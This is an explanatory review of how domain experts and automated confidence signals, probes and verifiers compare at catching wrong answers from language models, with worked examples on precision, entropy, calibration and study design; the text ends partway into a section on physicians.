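# Domain experts and automated confidence signals in spotting wrong answers from language models

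## What does it take to compare an expert with a detector fairly?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. People now use these models, through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to get answers on medicine, law and programming, and some of those answers are wrong. A domain expert or a detector can catch a wrong answer before anyone acts on it. A domain expert is a person with professional training in the field of the question, who reads the answer and judges it. A detector is an automated method that scores answers for likely error. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, which makes it harder to tell whether experts or detectors find more errors.

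### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly in the training text, so the model almost always gets them right, but facts are less regular. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn, but the wrong answers had the same form as a correct one.

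Kalai and colleagues also explain this mathematically. They prove that after its initial training on text, a model will produce errors at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. The misjudgment rate is high for facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could in principle teach the model to express uncertainty. But most of the tests that developers use to rank models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher by always guessing than by expressing uncertainty.

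### Points and curves

An expert reads an answer and either marks it as wrong or lets it pass, while a detector gives it a score. Some detectors use a confidence signal, a number computed from the model, such as the probability it assigned to the words it generated. Others are verifiers, which compare the answer with outside evidence such as a clinical guideline or a test suite. With either kind, somebody has to choose a threshold. If a high score means the answer is probably right, every answer that scores below the threshold gets a flag, a visible warning that it may be wrong.

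The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that a checker marks as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it marks as wrong. Neither means much alone, since a checker that marks every answer as wrong has a hit rate of 100%. Medical papers call the hit rate *sensitivity* and use *specificity* for 100% minus the false-alarm rate. Precision is the share of marked answers that are wrong, which is what a user wants to know when an answer is marked. It depends on both the checker and the base rate, the share of all answers that are wrong.

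Computer scientists often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 also depends on the base rate, so a high score does not necessarily show skill. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) tested random guessing alongside other methods. Guessing scored 0.43 on news summaries, 28% of which contained an error, and 0.79 on dialogue replies, 70% of which did.

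Both can be plotted on a graph with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side. A physician who has judged a set of answers gives one point. A detector gives a curve because its threshold can be adjusted, and each setting is a different point. Loosening the threshold produces more flags and more false alarms. The area under the curve, called the AUROC, is the chance that the detector scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

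One way to compare a single expert with the curve is to find the point where the detector has the expert's false-alarm rate and check whether its hit rate there is higher or lower than the expert's. Another is to match hit rates and compare specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. *Bridging the analog divide*, a study of software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, used this second method, with the software set to the average hit rate of ten human readers.

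Averaging several experts' hit rates and false-alarm rates can make them look less skilled than they are. Suppose two doctors are equally skilled, but one flags answers as wrong much more readily than the other. The cautious doctor has a hit rate of 56% with 5% false alarms, and the suspicious one has 94% with 40%. Their average is a hit rate of 75% with 22.5% false alarms. But under the usual bell-curve model of such judgements, an equally skilled doctor with 22.5% false alarms would catch about 85% of the wrong answers. Nobody averages the detector's curve in this way, so the detector looks better than it should in the comparison.

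Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a systematic review in which at least 70% of the papers comparing people with medical AI had used such averages. They reanalyzed a well-known skin cancer study in which the average of 22 dermatologists fell inside the AI's curve, which made the dermatologists look worse than the AI. Only four of the 22 were worse than this average. When Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted a summary curve through all the doctors' points, a standard method for combining studies of diagnostic tests, the area under it was 0.97, against 0.94 for the AI. The second decimal deserves little weight, because they read most of the points off published graphs by eye and the area depends partly on regions of the curve where few doctors work. But it is clear enough that averaging makes the doctors look worse than they are.

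The choice of the detector's threshold can also bias the comparison. A common rule, Youden's J, picks the threshold at which the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most. The rule is sensible, but a researcher who picks the threshold on the same cases used for testing fits it to chance variation in those cases. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found this in two of nine studies. Three others set the threshold to match a human reader's specificity, and four used a threshold from the vendor or the model.

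### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical exam questions and gets 890 right, and a detector flags 87% of the wrong answers and 21% of the right ones. These rates are real results for GPT-4o and a detector based on token probability, reported by Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. The detector's AUROC was 0.87. They set the threshold with Youden's J and don't describe checking it on a separate set of questions, so the flag rates probably overstate the detector's performance a little. The effect can't be large, because they had only one threshold to choose and about 2,500 questions to choose it with.

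The detector flags about 96 of the 110 wrong answers (87%) and about 187 of the 890 right answers. Only 96 of its 283 flags point to a real error, so its precision is 34%. The 14 or so wrong answers it misses are confident errors, meaning that the confidence signal gave them a high score.

In general, with base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*:

precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

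As models improve, *b* shrinks. The table keeps the detector fixed and changes only how often the model errs.

| Share of answers wrong | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 348 | 126 | 73% |
| 11% | 110 | 96 | 187 | 34% |
| 2% | 20 | 17 | 206 | 8% |

If a model errs on 2% of questions, someone who checks every flagged answer will check about 13 answers for each error found. This is because there are far more right answers for the detector to flag by mistake, not because it has become worse at telling right from wrong.

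A detector's performance may not stay fixed, however. Across the nine models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better in the more accurate models, which might offset some of the loss in precision. Offsetting all of it would take a large improvement. To keep a precision of 34% with the model that errs 2% of the time, and still catch 87% of errors, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 3.5% instead of 21%.

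*HalluPeer* (2026) provides a real example close to the bottom row. It describes detectors for hallucinations, meaning unfounded statements, in peer reviews of scientific papers. Annotators identified 20 hallucinations in 1,161 genuine reviews from a machine learning conference, a base rate of 1.7%. The best detector found all 20 but had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%, which works out to about 252 false alarms and a precision near 7%.

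An expert who catches 60% of errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of right answers would have a precision of about 20% on the model that gets 2% of its answers wrong, more than twice the detector's. So a checker with a lower hit rate can be more useful where errors are rare. For the same reason, comparing precision or F1 between two studies with different base rates is a poor way to judge which checker is better. Hit rates and false-alarm rates are easier to compare across studies because neither depends on the base rate by definition, but both still depend on which right and wrong answers were tested.

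### Different questions for the expert and the detector

Comparing an expert's hit rate from one study with a detector's from another can easily mislead. *QUADAS-C*, a 2021 tool for judging studies that compare diagnostic tests, starts from a preference for testing both in the same study. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* explains that QUADAS-C covers comparisons of a model with a clinician. Users of the tool have to ask whether both judged the same cases or randomly assigned ones, and whether each did so without access to the other's verdict.

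Wrong answers are much harder to spot in some collections than in others. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested several detectors on answers that a model had based on a supplied document. A detector that they had trained for the task scored an F1 of 0.73 when the document was under 1,000 characters long and 0.50 when it was over 5,000. An expert tested on long documents may therefore score lower than a detector tested on short ones only because the documents were longer.

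The same output on the same text can receive very different scores. Some detectors mark individual passages, so a researcher has to decide what counts as finding the right one. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, give an example in which an identical prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference labels mark characters, words, names or sentences and on the metric used with each. They conclude that a detector's score reflects both the detector and the benchmark. An expert's score also depends on the benchmark.

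Some studies have compared people and detectors directly. CH-Wang and colleagues had the model Llama 2 write news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions from source material, then gave the same outputs to a human judge and several detectors. The best detector was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

| F1 for finding outputs with an error | News summaries | Dialogue replies | Restaurant descriptions |
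|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Token probability | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Human judge | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The probe beat the human on all three tasks. Token probability beat the human only on news, where the judge had to check each summary against a whole article, and was hardly better than guessing on the other two tasks. The "expert human", as CH-Wang and colleagues call their judge, was one professional annotator who checked texts against their sources. The comparison is a fair test of careful reading, but it gives little evidence of how much a cardiologist's knowledge would help in judging an answer on cardiology.

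### Hurried experts, and experts without their books

Researchers have compared people with software for longer in medical imaging than in work on language models, and the best-known lesson from imaging is that time limits affect the result. In the CAMELYON16 competition of 2015 and 2016, pathologists and 32 algorithms looked for the spread of breast cancer in 129 slides of lymph node tissue. According to *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*, the best algorithm had an area under the curve of 0.994, and pathologists working to a time limit had 0.810. Without the limit, the human figure was 0.966, about level with the 0.960 average of the top five algorithms. The time limit therefore accounted for most of the apparent gap between the pathologists and the best algorithm.

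Whether the time limit was unfair depends on the claim. Pathologists do work under pressure, so a result under a realistic limit is evidence about ordinary practice, but not about what an expert is able to see. Some limits are hard to defend as a test of either. For example, *Artificial intelligence-based model for predicting pulmonary arterial hypertension on chest x-ray images* compared its algorithm with doctors who had at most five seconds for each X-ray.

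Access to information matters as much as time. Digital Watch's *AI performance in image-based medical diagnosis is equivalent to human performance* summarises a review that found only 14 studies suitable for an accurate comparison of doctors with deep learning. Doctors detected 86% of disease and deep learning 87%, but the doctors didn't have the patient information they would use in real life. Experts checking written answers are at a similar disadvantage if they have no reference works. A lawyer without a legal database can't reliably check whether an unfamiliar case exists, so a verifier that can query one has an advantage unrelated to judgement. For a fair comparison, the expert should have the same sources as the verifier. Confidence signals use no outside evidence, so comparing them with experts is informative whether or not the experts have reference works, provided that the researcher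 reports which condition was used.

### When the experts who fix the truth disagree

Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which answers are wrong. Exam questions come with an answer key, but for most open-ended questions people vote on what counts as correct, and they don't all agree.

*Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* shows how much scores can depend on who sets the reference answer. Seven specialists reviewed brain-wave recordings for a kind of prolonged seizure, and their majority view served as the truth. Against it, the individual reviewers' hit rates ranged from 12.5% to 100%, and the algorithm's was 87.5%. Because each reviewer had helped form that majority, the researchers recalculated the rates with the reviewer being scored left out of the panel. One reviewer's rate fell from 75% to 60%, and the algorithm's rose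 to 100% against the same reduced panel, but the number of true cases also fell from eight to five. With so few cases, a single changed vote moves a hit rate by 12 to 20 points, so I would not rank the reviewers or the algorithm on these figures.

Annotators of ordinary text do little better. Chen and colleagues trained 18 people to check sentences against a source document. Individually, they were right about 77% of the time, and where two agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six votes per sentence. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, agreement among the three annotators whose labels served as the correct answers was between 0.39 and 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe was trained on thousands of labels from the same group. Some of its lead over the human judge may therefore reflect the group's labeling habits, although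 the judge could study those labels too.

Bad labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Chen and colleagues tested a detector against labels made by another language model instead of people, a practice that is now common. The detector, itself a language model prompted with a few examples, scored an F1 of 0.93 against the machine-made labels and 0.69 against the human ones. Two models that make the same mistakes will agree even when both are wrong, which raises the score. When Chen and colleagues instead flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the same detector's score fell to 0.61.

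### Inserted errors

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by inserting errors themselves. If they change a dose or a date in a correct text, they know exactly where the error is. Belikova and Rykov call such errors synthetic and distinguish them from natural errors, which a model makes in the ordinary course of answering. They place semi-natural errors between the two. The model makes these errors itself, but the researcher makes them likely, for instance by withholding a document the model needs.

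Inserted errors make it easy to test many experts on the same material, but the model didn't write them. If the right dose is 5 mg and a model writes "50 mg" itself, it does so because it gave "50 mg" a fairly high probability, so a detector that looks for improbable words may miss the error. If a researcher changes a correct "5 mg" to "50 mg" and runs the text back through the model, the model may give the new figure a probability of 1%, and the same detector flags it. The physician reads identical text in both cases. A test built on inserted errors can therefore favour detectors that rely on likelihood, because it leaves out the errors that are hardest for them to detect. It gives no such advantage to a verifier that looks up the dose.

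Chen and colleagues' trained detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on a collection of wrong answers that a model had been instructed to write, but the same method scored 0.67 and 0.66 on two collections of natural errors. Base rates differed between the collections, but not by enough to explain a drop of that size. Chen and colleagues add that the two kinds of error look similar to the human eye, which suggests that using instructed errors makes the task easier for detectors more than it does for people. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) reports that machine translation researchers had already argued in 2023 that synthetic errors differ fundamentally from the ones translation systems really make.

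The bias need not always favour the detector. CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on either natural or inserted errors and tested them on the other kind. On news summaries, a probe trained on natural errors scored 0.75 on natural errors but only 0.17 on inserted ones, which people had made by editing human-written summaries. On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on natural errors scored slightly higher on inserted errors (0.94) than on natural ones (0.90). Training on inserted errors had a more consistent effect, with those probes scoring 9 to 19 points lower on natural errors than probes trained on natural ones.

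Training on inserted errors can still work. The detector in *HalluPeer* that found all 20 genuine errors was trained only on inserted ones. Twenty errors are too few to measure its hit rate precisely, since a detector with a true hit rate of 85% would find all of them about one time in 26. But the test used errors that reviewers had really made, which matters more for a comparison with experts than where the training data came from.

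## How do automated signals tell that an answer may be wrong?

A confidence signal measures a model's uncertainty, or how widely its probability spreads over competing answers, while a verifier checks the answer against outside evidence. The two can disagree because a model may have high uncertainty about a right answer or give nearly all its probability to a wrong one. A physician who spots a wrong dose is more like a verifier, since her knowledge of the drug did not come from the model.

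### The probability of an answer

On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single token, such as "B". The simplest confidence signal is the probability the model assigned to that token. To calculate it, a researcher reads the probabilities of all the option letters and rescales them to add up to 1. If this gives 0.70 for B, 0.20 for A, 0.07 for C and 0.03 for D, the signal is 0.70. A detector with a threshold of 0.80 would flag the answer.

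Entropy also takes account of how the remaining probability spreads over the other options. For options with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ,

entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ)

The entropy here is 0.86 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if one option had all the probability, and 1.39 if all four had equal shares. If B had 0.70 and A had the other 0.30, the top probability would be the same but the entropy would fall to 0.61, because only two options would have any probability. High entropy suggests an error, so a detector flags answers above the threshold instead of below it.

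The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of 36% and one of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.004%, although the model was equally sure of each word. Researchers correct for length by averaging the logarithms over the *n* tokens:

average log-probability = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

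An answer's average log-probability can obscure low confidence in the one word that matters. Suppose a 100-token answer about a drug gives the dose a probability of only 0.10 and every other token 0.98. Its average log-probability is −0.043, while an answer with 0.95 on every token scores −0.051, so the answer with the doubtful dose looks slightly safer.

One signal is the lowest token probability in the answer. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, compared signals for predicting which maths problems a small open model, Qwen3-4B, could solve. The lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for solvable and unsolvable problems. Two methods that needed five answers per problem did about as well. Self-consistency (how often the answers agree) scored 0.78, and semantic entropy scored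 0.75. Methods that used only the question reached at most 0.57 without special training.

Token probabilities also mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model filling the gap in "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates". With probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold", the entropy is 0.90 nats. If the model instead split the 0.6 equally between "raise" and "lift", the entropy would rise to 1.31, although the forecast would be no less certain.

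### Asking the model how sure it is

A user can measure a model's expressed confidence with just one more question, by asking it to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 1. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) groups these ratings with methods that infer confidence from hedges such as "probably". In a related method, tested in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked a model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to the word "True". This probability might be more informative than a written rating, but the method requires access to token probabilities.

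Models usually state too much confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier studies that found expressed confidence overconfident and unreliable. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error. A researcher sorts answers into groups by their stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share that are right in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

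calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.95, and 80% of those 60 are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70, and 65% of them are right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

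A poorly calibrated signal can still help find errors. If a model overstates its confidence by 0.2 on every answer, the ranking of its answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC. The user only has to move the threshold. But a model that is right 90% of the time and always states 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't help find the wrong 10%. Pesaranghader and Li recommend calibration error for catching confident errors that entropy misses. Calibration error can show that a model is overconfident in general, but researchers can only compute it on answers already known to be right or wrong, so it can't identify which new answer is wrong.

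### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues studied it further in a 2024 *Nature* paper. Semantic entropy measures variation in meaning instead of wording, so answers that differ only in using "raise" or "lift" count as the same. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups.

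For example, suppose ten answers to a question about a drug's starting dose fall into three groups. Six give 5 mg in various wordings, three give 10 mg and one gives 50 mg. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their natural logarithms are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Multiplying each share by its logarithm, adding up and reversing the sign gives

semantic entropy = (0.6 × 0.51) + (0.3 × 1.20) + (0.1 × 2.30) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

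The result would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues would score 1.10, the highest value possible with three samples. Semantic entropy catches this kind of error best, because a model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time.

Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so a user who received "50 mg" would see the same 0.90 as one who received "5 mg". A simple alternative scores each answer by the share of samples that agree with it, which would be 0.1 for "50 mg" and 0.6 for "5 mg". *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) calls this share the semantic probability.

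The method used to group answers can change the result. Fujikawa and Sato had a second language model judge whether one answer implies another. Another method, which takes less computation, is to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers whose embeddings are similar enough. Two long answers that differ only in one digit can have very similar embeddings, so this method may put a right answer and a wrong one in the same group.

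Answers can also vary because more than one is correct. For example, the accepted answers to a test question about the number of people on a criminal jury include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured how such complications affect confidence signals for GPT-5.4, using a score on which 0 is a random ranking of answers and 1 is a perfect one. When gaps in the model's knowledge were the only source of uncertainty, the best sampling method scored 0.745 and expressed confidence scored 0.625. With further sources of uncertainty added, including ambiguous questions, the sampling method fell to 0.385 and expressed confidence only to 0.542. Sampling may therefore be a worse signal than expressed confidence on the questions people actually ask, even though it does better on tidy exam questions.

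### Probes

A probe uses the model's internal state instead of its output. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of typically thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe turns one such list, *h*, into a probability that the answer is right:

p(right) = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* holds one weight for each activation, *w*·*h* is the sum of each activation times its weight, and *b* is a constant. If there are only three activations (2, −1 and 0.5), their weights are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4, and *b* is 0.1, then *w*·*h* + *b* = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0. The sigmoid of 1.0 is 0.73, so the probe estimates a 73% chance that the answer is right.

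To find *w* and *b*, a researcher has the model answer a few thousand questions, labels each answer as right or wrong, and records the activations at a chosen layer and token, often the last one. Logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, then adjusts *w* and *b* until right answers tend to get high probabilities and wrong answers low ones. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) is an early paper in this line of work, and its detector, SAPLMA, remains a common baseline.

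Fujikawa and Sato tested probes on three open models and four sets of short factual questions, one of them biomedical. A probe on the last token had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.93. Their own detector computes 256 features for each token, takes the highest value of each feature across the answer, and feeds those maxima into a linear classifier. Like using the lowest token probability, this preserves a strong signal at one point in the answer that averaging would dilute. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector had a hit rate of 68%, averaged over the models and question sets. A method that combines activations with five sampled answers had a hit rate of 69%, but it took 7 to 34 times as long as generating one answer, while the new detector added about 0.5% to the generation time.

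Long answers were harder to judge. Fujikawa and Sato tested answers of about 740 tokens, counting an answer as wrong if at least 10% of the checked names and other details lacked support. The last-token probe had AUROCs of only 0.62 and 0.63 on the two models tested, while Fujikawa and Sato's detector had 0.78 and 0.74. Experts mostly read long answers like these, so AUROCs from one-line trivia answers are a poor guide to how well a probe would do alongside experts.

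A probe also learns the definition of "wrong" used to label its training answers. Fujikawa and Sato used GPT-5 mini to label the short answers. When they relabelled a sample with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude labelled fewer biomedical answers as wrong, mostly because it accepted partly correct lists, and every detector's AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.06 on those questions. On the other three question sets, the average drop was at most 0.014.

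### Verifiers

A verifier typically breaks an answer into separate claims, retrieves evidence about each one, and flags any claim that the evidence contradicts or fails to support. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model states that the Bank of Canada's policy rate is 4.25%. The verifier retrieves a current figure of 5.00% and flags the claim, regardless of how confident the model was.

A verifier can check an answer by looking it up in a database, running a test on a piece of code, or using a second language model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. The weak point is the evidence, because if a search returns an outdated guideline, the verifier can flag a right answer or pass a wrong one. It may also be unable to check an answer when no document settles the question.

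Some detectors barely use the evidence they receive. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a classifier to compare answers with a supplied source text, then tested it again without the source. F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on answers to questions. On those questions, the classifier was mostly recognising features of the wrong answers, which ChatGPT had written on instruction. Chundru and Biswas suggest that many of these answers contain implausible names or numbers that stand out without the source.

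### Confident errors

Every signal based on the model's uncertainty has trouble detecting errors that the model makes consistently. If all ten answers give the same wrong dose, semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were right.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by sampling ten answers per question on most of seven datasets. The share of wrongly answered questions whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous general-knowledge questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. Semantic entropy was therefore zero for nearly all the wrong summaries.

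The 99% probably overstates how often the model repeated the same error. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, and the financial texts contained similar company names and figures, which a model could swap without changing the embedding much. A measure that uses the degree of similarity between samples, without grouping them, had an AUROC of 0.75 on GPT-5.4's summaries, compared with 0.49 for standard semantic entropy. GPT-5.4's samples must therefore have differed in ways that helped identify errors but were lost in the grouping. On GPT-4.1-mini's summaries, the same measure did no better than guessing.

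Token probabilities help detect some of these errors. Pawar and colleagues combined the average entropy of the tokens with the variation in confidence across samples. When all samples had the same meaning, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, still looked more certain than the median right answer. A signal unrelated to correctness would give about 50%, so token probabilities helped considerably on some datasets and not at all on others.

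The difference was large on a set of about 200 finance and law questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 and the token-based score had 0.75. Many of the errors there involve exact details, such as a date with the wrong year, which the grouping step may again miss. A trained classifier that combined both kinds of signal reached 0.76. No method was best in every case, and even the best one for each dataset reached only 0.67 to 0.81 with GPT-5.4.

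Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a strong association from training can override a decisive detail in the question, which could explain why a model is consistently wrong. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking because they associate it with short distances, even though the car has to be there.

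Hu and colleagues built Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists and a fact that rules one out, and the model has to pick the other. GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models got 2.5% to 37% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. In 36% to 80% of those errors, the model correctly answered separate questions about both relevant facts. Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, but their cause is still uncertain. A simple preference for famous names doesn't fit the results, since models erred less often when the wrong scientist was more famous.

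Hu and colleagues then ran several detectors on answers to these questions from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers | 0.528 |
| ICR Probe | Activations | 0.569 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Sampled answers | 0.580 |
| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.657 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided | Answer and true profiles | 0.809 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | Answer and true profiles | 0.987 |

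The detectors without evidence did little better than guessing. MiniCheck, a verifier, received the scientists' full profiles, and its contrastive version, which compares the two candidates, was almost perfect. Hu and colleagues warn that the methods did not have equal information. The questions came from those same profiles, so the verifier already had the text containing the answers, while a real verifier would first have to find the right page. When Hu and colleagues gave the profiles to the larger models before they answered, six of the eight model settings made no errors and the worst erred on 3.4% of questions. Good evidence may therefore help more if the model has it before answering than if a verifier uses it to check the answer.

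Scientist QA was also designed to be a hard case. SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.87 on ordinary trivia in Fujikawa and Sato's tests, which used the base version of the same 8B model. The Scientist QA results show how badly confidence signals can do on confident errors, but not how common such errors are in a clinic or a law office. Their frequency matters for the comparison with experts, because an expert's own knowledge is most valuable where the model's uncertainty gives no warning.

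### Detectors in an unfamiliar field

Unlike token probability and semantic entropy, probes and trained verifiers have to be trained on labelled answers. These are expensive in specialist fields because experts have to check them, so developers would like to train a detector on general questions and use it in medicine or law.

Fujikawa and Sato tried this by training detectors on three of their question sets and testing them on the fourth. The table gives the results for the biomedical questions.

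| AUROC on biomedical questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their probe, trained on biomedical questions | 0.899 | 0.913 | 0.884 |
| Their probe, trained on general questions | 0.779 | 0.868 | 0.858 |
| Probe plus sampled answers, trained on biomedical questions | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Probe plus sampled answers, trained on general questions | 0.862 | 0.860 | 0.877 |

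The probe lost 0.12 on the smallest model but only 0.03 on the largest. Adding sampled answers reduced the loss on all three models, probably because agreement between samples comes from the new answers and doesn't depend on the training questions. The questions were short and factual, so the results show that a probe can still work when the vocabulary and subject change. They give less reason to expect it to work when the answers change from one-line facts to a page of clinical reasoning.

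The classifier that Chundru and Biswas trained did much worse. Its AUROC was 0.977 on general text but 0.515 on biomedical claims paired with research abstracts, and it marked nearly every claim there as wrong. Its F1 on those claims was 0.517, the same score it would have gotten by marking all of them as wrong, since about 35% were.

Training on 484 biomedical examples raised the AUROC of the same kind of classifier only to 0.582. PubMedBERT, a different model that was pretrained on biomedical papers, reached 0.808 with the same examples. With only 106 test claims, that figure could easily be off by 0.09 either way, but the gap between the two models is too wide to be due to chance alone. The study can't separate the two causes of the fall from 0.977, because the test changed both the subject and the type of error. The general text contained errors that ChatGPT had been told to make, while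 the biomedical set consisted of scientific claims that abstracts support or contradict.

### Which signals users can obtain in 2026

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can compute every signal described here, but most people use closed models through a company's website or programming interface, which returns little besides text.

| Signal | What it requires | Available for closed reasoning models? |
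|---|---|---|
| Token probability, average log-probability, entropy over options | Token probabilities | Rarely |
| Expressed confidence | One more question | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers to the same question | Yes, at several times the cost |
| Probe | Activations and labelled answers | No |
| Verifier | The answer and outside evidence | Yes |

According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), OpenAI has withdrawn token probabilities from its interface for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Google has disabled them on Gemini 3 models, and Anthropic has never offered them. No leading company gives users its models' activations. None of the study's 13 detection methods that need this kind of access could be run on the three leading closed models.

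Reports differ on whether OpenAI's models provide token probabilities. *Why Don't You Know?* treats GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 as offering none, but Pawar and colleagues obtained them from GPT-5.4, though for only one candidate token at each position. Whether reasoning was switched on may explain the difference. A developer who posted *GPT-5.1/5.2* on OpenAI's forum in January 2026 got token probabilities from those models with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when requesting the answer in a fixed format. In a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support token probabilities.

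Partial access to token probabilities also reduces accuracy. With only one candidate per token, users can't calculate the entropy over the alternatives. On the finance and law questions, Pawar and colleagues raised the AUROC of their token-based score from 0.62 to 0.72 by using three candidates instead of one.

Even full access might help less with a reasoning model. Once its written steps lead to option C, the model is almost certain to output the letter C, so a high probability for that letter is little evidence that the steps were sound.

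Because of these restrictions, a physician who consults Claude or Gemini 3 today can't run the token-probability detector that Bentegeac and colleagues tested with GPT-4o on medical exam questions. One workaround is to have an open model read the closed model's answer and use the open model's token probabilities. As Pesaranghader and Li point out, this measures the open model's uncertainty rather than the closed model's, and the two may contain different information.

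A separate model can also estimate from the text alone whether an answer is right. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained one on answers from seven language models. It had an AUROC of 0.862 on new answers from those seven and also worked, without further training, on answers from thirteen other models. It is not strictly a confidence signal or a verifier, because it has no access to the answering model's uncertainty and does not check answers against evidence. It is most like an expert judging an answer without reference works, and both can be wrong because they lack the relevant knowledge.

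## Do physicians spot wrong medical answers better than detectors do?

Physicians whose task is to look for AI-written errors find most of them, but physicians who come across such errors during other work miss many. Whether a detector does better than physicians depends partly on whether the physicians were looking for errors.

Few studies compare physicians with detectors directly. The studies of physicians acting on AI advice included no detector, and Bentegeac and colleagues tested confidence signals without physicians, so comparing physicians with confidence signals means combining separate studies. In other studies, physicians and detectors judged the same texts, but the detectors were language models reading finished text, not confidence signals.

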